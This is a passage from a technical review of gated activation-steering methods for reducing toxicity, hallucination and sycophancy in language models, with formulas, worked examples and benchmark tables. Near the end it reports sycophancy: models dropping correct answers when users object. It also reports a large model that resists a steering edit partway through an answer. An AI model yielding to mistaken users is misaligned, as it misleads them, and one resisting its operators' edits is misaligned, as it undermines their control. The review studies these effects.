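The gate is a logistic probe at each layer. Toxicity labels apply to whole sentences and give no indication of which words are responsible, so Ferrando and colleagues average each sentence's activations over its tokens. They reduce the averages to their five main directions of variation and train the probe to tell source from control. At run time, the same probe reads one token at a time:

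g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

Here θ is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The gate value then mixes the original activation with the edited one, T(h):

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

Suppose the full edit adds (1.5, 0, 2) and the probe has learned θ = (0, 0, −2.2) and b = 0, so a low third number indicates toxicity. A harmless token with the activation (2, 2, 1) scores −2.2, which gives a gate value of 0.1. Its activation becomes (2.15, 2, 1.2), which is close to the original. A toxic token with the activation (1, 1, −1) scores 2.2, which gives a gate value of 0.9. Its activation becomes (2.35, 1, 0.8), which is close to the fully edited (2.5, 1, 1).

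For an edit that adds a vector, this mixing multiplies the steering strength by g. It also works for other kinds of edits. Ferrando and colleagues tried three methods. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a mean-difference vector, inference-time intervention (ITI) pushes activations at right angles to a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts.

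DSAS usually needs a higher strength than the same edit without a gate. A toxic sentence contains many harmless words, so the average activations of toxic and non-toxic sentences are closer together than those of toxic and non-toxic tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the token averages was 2.84 times the gap between the sentence averages. An edit sized for sentence averages is therefore too weak for the tokens that the gate selects.

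The gate is only moderately accurate. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, it classified 76 to 80 percent correctly, depending on the model. In posts where people had marked the toxic words, it ranked a marked token above an unmarked one 70 to 76 percent of the time. When Ferrando and colleagues added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate's output was close to 0.5 for every input, so DSAS became constant steering at about half strength. A hard gate with an equally uninformative detector might never turn steering on.

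### MERA and the smallest sufficient edit

Ferrando and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST, AlphaSteer and a third gated method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA). Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, designed MERA to reduce wrong answers on tasks with known labels. They train a linear probe w·h to predict the model's error, then look for the smallest edit that brings the prediction down to a limit c. If w·h is already at or below c, they leave the activation unchanged. Otherwise:

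h′ = h − ((w·h − c) / ‖w‖²)·w

The smallest edit is along w, because any perpendicular movement would make the edit longer without changing the prediction. With w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation (2, 2, 1) has a prediction of 2. If c is 0.5, the excess is 1.5, and subtracting 1.5w gives (1.1, 2, −0.2), whose prediction is 0.5. The same formula therefore determines both whether to edit an activation and how strongly.

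Hedström and colleagues choose c by testing K values on N held-out examples. They accept a value only if accuracy rises by more than √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)), where δ is the chance of error they allow. With 10 values, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the rise must exceed 6.2 percentage points. If no value passes, MERA does not steer. They tested MERA on five tasks with six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, reading the answers in two ways. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 comparisons, stayed the same in 34 and fell slightly in two.

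Those tasks did not include toxicity, and *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA does not directly address open-ended text. The DSAS comparison therefore used MERA for a purpose it was not originally designed for when measuring its toxicity results.

### The same edit with and without DSAS

For the comparison, the models responded to prompts from a dataset of engineered toxic requests, and a RoBERTa classifier, a small language model trained to recognize toxic text, scored the answers. Ferrando and colleagues measured side effects using perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

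Both the correction and the damage grow with steering strength, so researchers run each method at many strengths and plot toxicity against capability. One method is better than another if it keeps more capability at the same toxicity. Ferrando and colleagues found that DSAS improved this tradeoff for all three edits, whether capability was measured by perplexity or MMLU. On HumanEval, a programming test, DSAS made no difference to LinEAS in the smaller Qwen model, because constant LinEAS had done no damage there.

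The table shows one point from each curve, the lowest toxicity the method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5 percent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 percent of its original value. Each cell gives the toxicity percentage, perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.5 / 13.7 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.7 / 74.2 |
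| CAA, always-on | 13.7 / 14.3 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 73.1 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 / 14.2 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.8 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 73.0 |
| ITI, always-on | 16.5 / 14.0 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 15.0 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 11.0 / 72.7 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 / 14.1 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 14.9 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 11.1 / 72.7 |
| LinEAS, always-on | 9.8 / 14.0 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 14.8 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 11.0 / 73.6 |
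| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 / 14.3 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 15.5 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 11.1 / 73.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.3 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 74.3 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 14.0 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 14.9 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 11.0 / 72.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 / 14.2 / 60.0 | 6.9 / 15.3 / 52.9 | 16.3 / 11.1 / 72.7 |

Adding DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine pairs, by 18 to 65 percent. Each always-on version used its best strength within the same limits on damage, so an overly strong edit does not explain DSAS's advantage. DSAS generated tokens only 2 to 6 percent more slowly than always-on CAA.

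Gated methods did not always do better, though, and the choice of edit can matter as much as whether it has a gate. In Gemma, always-on CAA left less toxicity than CAST, MERA or AlphaSteer, although it beat MERA by only a tenth of a point. In the smaller Qwen model, always-on LinEAS beat the same three methods. In the larger Qwen model, CAST beat two of the three DSAS combinations.

A hard gate can limit the correction. In Gemma, CAST's gate seldom fired, so raising the steering strength hardly reduced toxicity, while MMLU scores stayed intact. AlphaSteer fits a full matrix, which Ferrando and colleagues say makes it prone to overfitting when examples are scarce. Sheng and colleagues had used about 14,000 benign prompts to build their matrix.

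In a small demonstration, Ferrando and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, which stood in for toxic content. With always-on CAA, the model continued a story about an old man in a forest with a remark about programming. With DSAS at twice the strength, it carried on with the story. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with DSAS avoided mentioning them and wrote nonsense about file names, so a gate can protect unrelated text without improving the edit itself.

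Ferrando and colleagues also trained the gate together with LinEAS. Joint training lowered Gemma's toxicity to 0.9 percent but did no better than ordinary DSAS in either Qwen model. It needed a penalty for changing control sentences, because otherwise the gate moved close to 1 for every token and the steering was always on again.

### Steering fewer tokens or the right ones

A gated edit changes fewer tokens, so it might do less damage simply because it does less. Eshraghi and colleagues tested this by giving several gates the same quota of tokens, with the same vector and strength. One gate chose tokens at random. Another chose those whose activations were least aligned with the desired behavior. A third, called CLABS, set the probability of steering each token from the current misalignment and its recent history:

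p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

Here e is how far the current token falls short of a target alignment, ē is a running average of e over roughly the last five tokens, and p₀ is a constant that keeps steering within the quota. CLABS limits p to between 0 and 1. Eshraghi and colleagues set κ₁ to 1.0 and κ₂ to 0.2, so a lasting shortfall adds 1.2e to the probability. If e changes sign at every token, a positive e adds only about 1.02e.

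Steering a random half of the tokens in Gemma 2 2B lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Choosing the half with CLABS lowered it by 0.24, or by 0.21 without the history term. CLABS roughly doubled the reduction, and most of that gain came from the current token.

They also measured the perplexity of the models' answers to ordinary instructions under the same steering.

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
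|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| All | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 22.3 |

Steering every token also made Gemma's answers more repetitive. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.91 to 0.68, while with CLABS it fell only to 0.90. But the always-on edit applied about twice as much steering in total as CLABS, so the random gate, which steered as many tokens as CLABS, is the better comparison.

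### GAPS: choosing coordinates as well as tokens

DSAS can leave a token almost unchanged, but when it acts, it changes every coordinate of the activation, all 2,560 of them in Gemma-3 4B. GAPS, a coordinate mask by Fereidouni and colleagues, adds two tests for each coordinate to an existing gate such as CAST or DSAS.

The separability test asks whether a coordinate differs reliably between toxic and non-toxic examples. For coordinate d, it computes

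AUROC_d = P(value in a toxic example > value in a non-toxic example)

For a coordinate with no information, the measured value varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12·N₁·N₂))

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. GAPS keeps the coordinate if |AUROC_d − 0.5| > 7σ₀. The test works in both directions because toxic text raises some coordinates and lowers others.

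Fereidouni and colleagues used 5,000 examples of each kind, so σ₀ is about 0.0058 and a coordinate passes if its AUROC is below 0.46 or above 0.54. This is a strict test of whether a difference is real, but it also passes coordinates where the difference is very small.

The posterior test runs at every token and asks whether the coordinate's current value x looks toxic. Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to the coordinate's values in toxic examples and another to its values in non-toxic ones. If f(x; μ, σ) is the height at x of a curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

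P(toxic | x) = f(x; μ₁, σ₁) / (f(x; μ₁, σ₁) + f(x; μ₂, σ₂))

GAPS edits the coordinate only if this probability exceeds 0.5. Suppose the toxic values have a mean of 2 and the non-toxic values a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. GAPS would then edit a value of 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.73, but not a value of 3.5, which gives 0.27.

The two tests produce masks of zeros and ones, and the full edit is

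h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post ⊙ v)

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate.

The posterior formula assumes that toxic and non-toxic text are equally common. If only 5 percent of text were toxic, the toxic curve would have to be more than 19 times as high as the non-toxic curve for a text to be more likely toxic than not. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest adjusting the formula for mostly benign traffic but did not test this.

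They generated 10 continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts. Like Ferrando and colleagues, they used a RoBERTa classifier and limits of 5 percent on perplexity and 3 percent on MMLU. Their MMLU figure is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. Each cell gives the toxicity percentage, MMLU probability and perplexity.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.52 / 0.586 / 16.1 | 6.42 / 0.539 / 13.4 |
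| CAST | 3.70 / 0.570 / 15.9 | 3.56 / 0.550 / 14.0 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14 / 0.569 / 15.7 | 2.12 / 0.546 / 14.0 |
| DSAS | 3.52 / 0.573 / 15.8 | 4.06 / 0.545 / 13.8 |
| DSAS, separability test only | 2.06 / 0.571 / 16.3 | 3.18 / 0.544 / 14.0 |
| DSAS, posterior test only | 1.26 / 0.572 / 15.3 | 1.86 / 0.540 / 14.1 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48 / 0.569 / 16.5 | 2.32 / 0.538 / 14.1 |

Gemma produced 326 toxic continuations out of 5,000 without an edit, 176 with DSAS, and 24 with DSAS and GAPS together. Most of the improvement came from the posterior test. In Qwen, DSAS did better with the posterior test alone than with both tests.

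Fereidouni and colleagues chose the separability test's factor of 7 using the same Gemma experiment that produced the 0.48 percent result. This probably makes GAPS look only slightly better than it is, since every whole-number factor from 5 to 9 gave between 0.40 and 0.70 percent, far below the result for DSAS alone.

Their study shows always-on steering only in the plots, not in the results table. In both models, it had higher perplexity than CAST or DSAS at the same toxicity, and adding GAPS matched or improved on those two. Steering at layer 18 instead of layer 15 gave the same ordering. The GAPS versions preserved more of Gemma's MMLU performance than always-on steering did. In Qwen, the methods hardly differed on MMLU over most of the toxicity range, and the versions without GAPS declined faster only at high strengths. In a separate test, which steered Qwen away from concepts such as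 "baby" and "church", CAST at high strengths reduced MMLU performance more than always-on steering did.

### Small models and automatic scores

Gated steering gave a better trade-off than always-on steering in five models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so this ranking is fairly well established for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Ferrando and colleagues found that CAA with DSAS cut toxicity by 81 percent in Gemma 2 2B, while Fereidouni and colleagues found that DSAS cut it by 46 percent in Gemma-3 4B. The two groups used different prompts and edited different parts of the network. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) measures toxicity with the Perspective API, so its scores are not comparable with those from the RoBERTa classifiers.

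Bland or broken text can also get a low toxicity score. The perplexity figures for DSAS and GAPS would not reveal this problem, because they measure how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia, not the quality of what it writes after a toxic prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) examined the detoxified text and found that CAA reduced the variety of wording in Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

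Steered text can also remain contemptuous after the swear words are gone. In one of Eshraghi and colleagues' examples, the unedited model continued a rant about a gaming community with a crude insult. One of their gated versions dropped the profanity but still called the members attention seekers and "drama queens/kings".

Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are also easy cases for a toxicity gate, since they rarely resemble abuse. False alarms are more likely on news reports that quote slurs or messages from people describing harassment. Neither the DSAS nor the GAPS experiments measured side effects on such text.

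Larger models may respond to the edit differently from smaller ones. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped partway through a steered answer, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the user's question while the steering was still active. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this. That steering pushed the model away from what the user asked for, so a large model might not resist an edit that only makes its language less abusive.

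## Steering against hallucination, with and without a detector

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or made up as if it were fact. An activation edit can make a model refuse a request just by changing its behavior, but it can correct a wrong date only if the model has learned the right one. Otherwise, the best the edit can do is make the model say it doesn't know.

Much of the research uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" An evasive answer like "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so researchers also score whether each answer is informative.

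### A constant push toward truth

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced ITI, an edit to attention heads that later work on hallucination uses as the always-on baseline. ITI is also one of the edits that Ferrando and colleagues later gated with DSAS. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head draws its own information from earlier tokens and outputs a short list of numbers. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

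ITI trains a separate probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate. While the model writes, ITI adds αθ to the output of each selected head, where θ is that head's direction for truthfulness and α sets the strength. The shift is the same for every question and every token of the answer. ITI raised the TruthfulQA truthfulness score of Alpaca, an early instruction-trained version of Llama, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Using the mean difference between true and false answers as θ worked much better than using the probe's weights, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's later finding that the best detector is not the best steering direction. Stronger steering made answers less helpful, because the model increasingly declined to comment.

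A constant shift is applied whether or not the model is already right, so it can also make a correct answer wrong. True answers in TruthfulQA often deny that anything dramatic happens, so a direction learned from them may partly represent denial. Suppose the shift adds 1 to the score of "nothing happens". It corrects the model on the watermelon question, where the false answer leads by 0.5. But if the model is asked what happens to someone who swallows a button battery, it might correctly favor "it can burn the throat" by 0.5, and the same shift would make it answer that nothing happens.

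Scaling the edit to the activation reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) examines steering whose strength depends on how far an activation extends along the mean difference between correct and faulty reasoning. The two groups overlap so much that correct reasoning receives 39 percent of the strength meant for faulty reasoning. The paper proposes a direction that separates the groups better by giving less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

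### Why the question seldom gives a hallucination away

CAST can decide whether to steer before the model starts answering because harmfulness depends mostly on the request. The same question can produce both true and false answers, so hallucination is a property of the answer.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5 1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct answers and at least two hallucinated ones. The activations at the end of each prompt were identical before correct and hallucinated answers, so no detector reading them could have predicted which kind would follow. For nearly all of these prompts, the two kinds of answer diverged at the first generated token.

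In Akarlar's experiment, the activations at the end of a prompt predicted how often the model would hallucinate on it, with a correlation of 0.78. A per-prompt gate can therefore pick out risky questions, but on many of them it will also steer answers that would have been right.

Prediction is weaker with a single answer per question. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict wrong answers to trivia questions. Probes reading the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of only 0.63 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.60 in Pythia 6.9B. Reading the first four tokens of the answer did not help much, perhaps because the relevant fact often comes later.

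### Steering with backtracking

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, designed a gate that reads the answer as the model writes it. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), trains a probe on each attention head using complete questions and answers, then keeps the 24 best heads. From the tenth token onward, it averages the selected probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong. If this average p exceeds a threshold β, FASB steers with a strength of

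r = α·p

and otherwise leaves the model alone. In the main TruthfulQA test, α was 60 and β was 0.4. A p of 0.55 gives a strength of 33, while a p of 0.39 gives zero.

By the time the gate fires, the model may already have written the false claim. FASB therefore deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with the edit on. The edit then stays on at the same strength until the answer ends, with no further checks, so a false alarm affects everything that follows.

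Cheng and colleagues compared FASB with ITI and CAST in Llama 2 7B Chat. Two other language models judged whether each written answer was truthful and informative. The main score, True×Info, is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. With fixed answer choices, MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks a true answer above every false one, and MC2 is the share of the model's probability that goes to true answers. All figures are percentages.

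| Method | Truthful | Informative | True×Info | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 | 33.4 | 51.1 |
| ITI | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 38.3 | 57.2 |
| CAST | 67.7 | 86.2 | 58.3 | 33.9 | 51.2 |
| FASB, probe weights | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 48.7 | 66.6 |
| FASB, mean difference | 88.4 | 95.0 | 83.9 | 46.1 | 64.3 |

With probe weights as the steering vector, FASB made answers about as truthful as ITI did and kept 5 points more informativeness. With the mean difference instead, FASB lost only 4.5 points of informativeness, but its answers were also less truthful. CAST barely changed truthfulness and made answers less informative, so it did worse than no edit. CAST was designed for refusals, and its gate uses only the question.

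The main risk of steering too strongly is that the model evades questions. When Cheng and colleagues raised the steering strength α to 100, 98 percent of answers were truthful but only 19 percent were informative.

They also changed one part of FASB at a time, using the version with probe weights.

| Version | True×Info | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.56 | 48.71 | 66.58 |
| Same strength whenever the gate fires | 82.08 | 42.96 | 62.06 |
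| Same strength on every answer | 76.11 | 38.31 | 57.15 |
| Gate reads only the question | 72.55 | 41.86 | 59.88 |
| No backtracking | 62.11 | 35.01 | 53.55 |
| Threshold of zero | 78.16 | 46.63 | 66.15 |
| Backtracking to the start of the answer | 81.60 | 48.83 | 67.62 |
| Check the finished answer, then start again | 81.96 | 50.67 | 67.48 |

Adaptive strength clearly helped the model choose among given answers, raising MC1 by almost 6 points and MC2 by 4.5. It did not help the model write its own answers, and it lowered True×Info by 1.5 points.

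Backtracking matters much more. Without it, True×Info fell below the unedited model's 66.50, so starting to steer partway through an answer was worse than not steering. Akarlar's results also favor acting early. Replacing one activation in a hallucinated answer with the matching activation from a correct answer to the same prompt repaired 29 percent of answers at the first generated token and only 12.5 percent at the third. But each figure comes from 24 trials, and a repeat of the first-token test repaired only 12.5 percent, so the decline could be noise.

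With a threshold of zero, FASB's gate fires on every answer at the first check, so the method becomes always-on steering with a variable strength. This version still scored 78.16 on True×Info and 46.63 on MC1, close to the full method and above ITI on both. These results cast doubt on Cheng and colleagues' explanation that FASB beats ITI partly because it leaves correct answers alone.

The gate may have been barely selective. At a threshold of 0.4, it fired on 407 answers, most of them at the first check. Cheng and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, so if that count covers one half of TruthfulQA, the gate fired on nearly every question in that half, even though about two thirds of the unedited answers were already truthful. FASB's lead over ITI would then come mainly from the strength and direction of its steering, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the value of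 skipping correct answers.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA also helped on other datasets, but their lead over ITI was smaller. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, MC2 rose from 49.5 to 59.3 percent, compared with 56.5 for ITI. On TriviaQA, it rose from 61.2 to 67.6 percent, compared with 66.5 for ITI.

### Two experiments in which detection did not lead to correction

Roy and colleagues tested whether a direction that reveals hallucinations can also fix them. They used seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters and 500 questions from TriviaQA. For each model, they added the mean difference in activations between correct and wrong answers to the residual stream once, at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried three positive and three negative strengths, and counted a correction when a wrong answer became an exact match for the right one.

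The edit corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. The result was the same with a second choice of layer and with random sampling of the answers.

This test is narrower than the one for ITI, which edits many heads at every token. The questions also differ, since a model can score on TruthfulQA by declining to repeat a misconception, while TriviaQA requires a particular name or date that a small model may never have learned. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the seven models, answered 13 percent of the questions correctly.

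A result of exactly zero is also surprising, because any edit that changes answers should fix a few by luck. Akarlar found that resampling without an edit gave a correct answer 10 percent of the time, though on prompts chosen because the model sometimes got them right. Roy and colleagues' edit may have left most answers in the main test unchanged, or damaged them so badly that none could match the correct answer. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their settings could explain the result, and that it applies only to edits at a single layer and position.

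*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) used better controls and found a similar gap on medical questions. It tested three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Its probes predicted hallucinations from neurons, the individual values inside a layer's MLP, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

The study tested edits based on the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation, and the mean difference between hallucinated and correct answers. It compared these with random neurons, unrelated directions and an edit of zero strength, using questions not used to build the edits. Changing the selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on the study's scale, against 0.008 for random neurons, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Raising the strength did not make correct answers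 more likely. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit.

Some of those comparisons were unlikely to detect one. Llama hallucinated on 89 questions in the largest PubMedQA set, and the edit was tested on a fifth of the data, so the test included only about 18 of those questions. The result is more reliable on the two medical exam datasets, where hallucinations were common. The edits acted at a single layer, as in Roy and colleagues' experiment, so edits across several layers might do better.

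The detection figures also need care because they pool datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, hallucinated on 74 percent of questions from US medical licensing exams and 5 percent of those in the largest PubMedQA set. Based on the published counts, a detector given only the source dataset of each question would reach an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron, compared with the probe's 0.80. On the licensing questions alone, a Meditron probe reached only 0.58. Llama's probe reached 0.86, compared with 0.67 for dataset identity alone. A gate built on Meditron's probe might therefore respond mostly to the type of question, while one built on Llama's would have more information to use.

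### A gate cannot repair an ineffective edit

If W answers are wrong and C are right, the net number of answers a gated edit improves is

W × (share caught) × (share repaired) − C × (false alarm rate) × (share spoiled)

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions incorrectly, and an edit corrects 10 percent of the wrong answers it acts on but makes 5 percent of the right ones wrong. An always-on edit corrects 40 answers and makes 30 wrong, for a net gain of 10. A gate that applies the edit to 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones corrects 32 and makes 6 wrong, for a net gain of 26.

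If the edit repairs nothing, always-on steering loses 30 answers and the gated version loses 6. A better detector can shrink that loss but can't produce a gain, and leaving the model unedited avoids the loss entirely. A designer should therefore measure how often the edit repairs known wrong answers before building a detector for it.

Repeating a weak edit does not reliably correct errors. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares steering once, before the first arithmetic step of a solution, with steering before every step, on 512 problems. Repeated steering changed more results, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. Replacing activations over four tokens instead of one did raise Akarlar's repair rate from 12.5 to 33 percent, but that method copies activations from a correct answer to the same prompt, and a deployed system would not have that answer.

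### A learned edit in diffusion language models

The strongest recent positive result uses an edit that changes with the answer. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks and predict all the blanks at once, rather than writing from left to right. They keep the predictions they are most confident in, blank out the rest and predict again. Every round produces a complete draft, so a detector can be used to predict where the answer is heading before the model has committed to most of its words.

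TRACESTEER takes the draft from the previous round and uses a small trained network to compute a new steering vector for each position. A soft gate sets the strength for the whole round:

γ = sigmoid(g(round number, uncertainty of the previous predictions))

The sigmoid function keeps γ between 0 and 1, and g is another small trained network. Both networks learn from the correct answers to the training questions, with a penalty on large edits. The edit acts at one middle layer, as in the two negative experiments, but it acts in every round after the first.

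Each cell in the table gives the percentages of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA.

| Version | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.2 / 82.0 | 49.2 / 70.5 |
| Constant mean-difference vector | 50.0 / 84.4 | 54.1 / 74.6 |
| TRACESTEER | 57.4 / 89.3 | 58.2 / 83.6 |
| TRACESTEER with a fixed strength | 45.9 / 83.6 | 47.6 / 74.7 |
| TRACESTEER without the previous draft | 50.0 / 84.4 | 51.7 / 70.7 |

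Unlike ITI and FASB, TRACESTEER made answers both more truthful and more informative, so the gain in truthfulness did not come from making the models evasive. With a fixed steering strength instead of the gate, answers were less truthful than the unedited model's.

The test set had only 122 questions, and Zhang and colleagues used one random split of the data. LLaDA's gain in truthfulness is ten more truthful answers, and the fixed-strength version produced four fewer than no edit. The improvement in MC1 is firmer, with LLaDA answering 26 more questions correctly.

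The gate's strength mostly declines from round to round. The fixed-strength test removes both of the gate's inputs, so it can't show whether measuring uncertainty adds anything to a schedule that steers hard at first and then fades. The gate also never skips correction for a question, so TRACESTEER is closer to always-on steering with a variable strength than to a gate like CAST's.

The method also trains far more parameters than a steering vector does, 206 to 269 million, or about 3 percent of the size of the model. It needs verified answers to learn from. Its results on other tasks suggest that part of what it learns is how to answer test questions. On 122 questions from MMLU, it raised LLaDA's accuracy from 64 to 95 percent, but a few worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 85 percent without the method. Those examples add little knowledge, so many of the unedited model's errors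 probably came from the answer format.

### Abstaining or answering again

A detector can be useful even when no activation edit corrects the answer, because the system can still withhold the answer, look up the facts, or have the model try again. Roy and colleagues recommend the first two for flagged questions.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared reading a model's internal state with pushing on it. They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no definite answer or lack the information needed to answer them. For each question, they measured a margin, the score of the likeliest first token of an answer minus that of the likeliest first token of an abstention:

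Δ = best answer score − best abstention score

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the models did 98 percent of the time. On average, the margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions. Components in earlier layers pushed toward answering, while components in later layers pushed toward abstaining, often too weakly.

Multiplying the output of those later parts by as much as 1,000 hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the model tried to answer. A small network trained on the same parts' activations to decide whether to answer worked much better. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the model's own, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. It also worked on question sets it had not been trained on. However, the unanswerable questions were ones nobody could answer from the information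 given, and detecting a gap in the model's own knowledge may be harder.

When a detector raises a false alarm, abstaining always loses a correct answer, whereas a weak edit often leaves it correct. In Vankadaru and colleagues' experiment, Llama hallucinated on 208 of every 1,000 medical questions. A threshold that catches 90 percent of these hallucinations would withhold 187 of them along with about 265 correct answers. Catching half would withhold 104 hallucinations and about 74 correct answers. Losing these correct answers may be acceptable in medicine, especially if a person reviews the withheld questions.

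The FASB variant that checked the finished answer and then rewrote it from the start with steering did slightly better than the standard method, but took about twice as long for each answer it rewrote. Rewriting without steering can work only if the model sometimes gets the question right, and the system still needs a detector to recognize the better answer. At Akarlar's 10 percent success rate, five new attempts would include a correct answer at most 42 percent of the time.

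A detector that checks finished answers must also read the right token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) finds that the last token is a poor choice because models often drift or repeat themselves at the end. It uses the last token of the first sentence instead. For finished answers, the model's own confidence in its words may detect hallucinations as well as a probe does. Roy and colleagues found that confidence was the better detector in all five of their models with at least 410 million parameters, but Vankadaru and colleagues found the opposite in their medical tests.

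Looking up the facts supplies knowledge the model lacks, but it does not make steering safe. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering a model to rely on supplied text also lowers its accuracy when that text is misleading.

A system can also steer the model to abstain, as Sadeghi and Becker did. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tests this on questions that small models had answered wrongly. In Qwen3 1.7B, a single push made every answer begin like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest returned to answering the question. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced full refusals at the same rate. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push turned 87 percent of the openings into full refusals, while weaker pushes turned 30 to 40 percent. Pushing along a direction for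 correctness did not produce correct answers. A system that only needs to decline can print a fixed message when the detector fires, without steering the model.

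## Steering against sycophancy, including a gated medical system

A sycophantic model often answers correctly, then changes its answer when the user objects. In these cases the model has already learned the right answer, whereas a model that hallucinates may never have learned it. An edit against sycophancy therefore doesn't have to add knowledge, but it does have to stop the model from giving in to mistaken objections while still letting it accept valid corrections.

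Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim because the user seems to believe it, when the model would otherwise recognize the claim as false. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish this kind of agreement from excessive praise and from genuine agreement. Editing a model to change one of these behaviors may not affect the others. When Shapira and colleagues removed weights that supported factual sycophancy, the models did not consistently become less flattering about users' poems and arguments.

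*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward the user's position, and the answer gets worse as a result. A gate can detect the cue in the user's message, but whether the answer gets worse depends on whether the user is right, which is much harder to detect.

### Why resisting users also blocks valid corrections

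*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing an answer without evidence (unsupported yielding) from changing it in response to evidence (rational updating). In an example of unsupported yielding, a model correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, then calls him a poet when the user asks whether it is sure. In an example of rational updating, a model attributes a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky, then corrects this to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note. Averaged over four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B yielded on 70.5 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong answers when it received evidence.

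For both yielding and updating, Ma and colleagues computed the average shift in activations that the user's message caused. The directions of these two shifts had a cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84 in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. At a similarity of 0.6, moving an activation one unit against the yielding direction also moves it 0.6 units against the updating direction.

An obvious remedy is to remove the shared part of each direction before steering:

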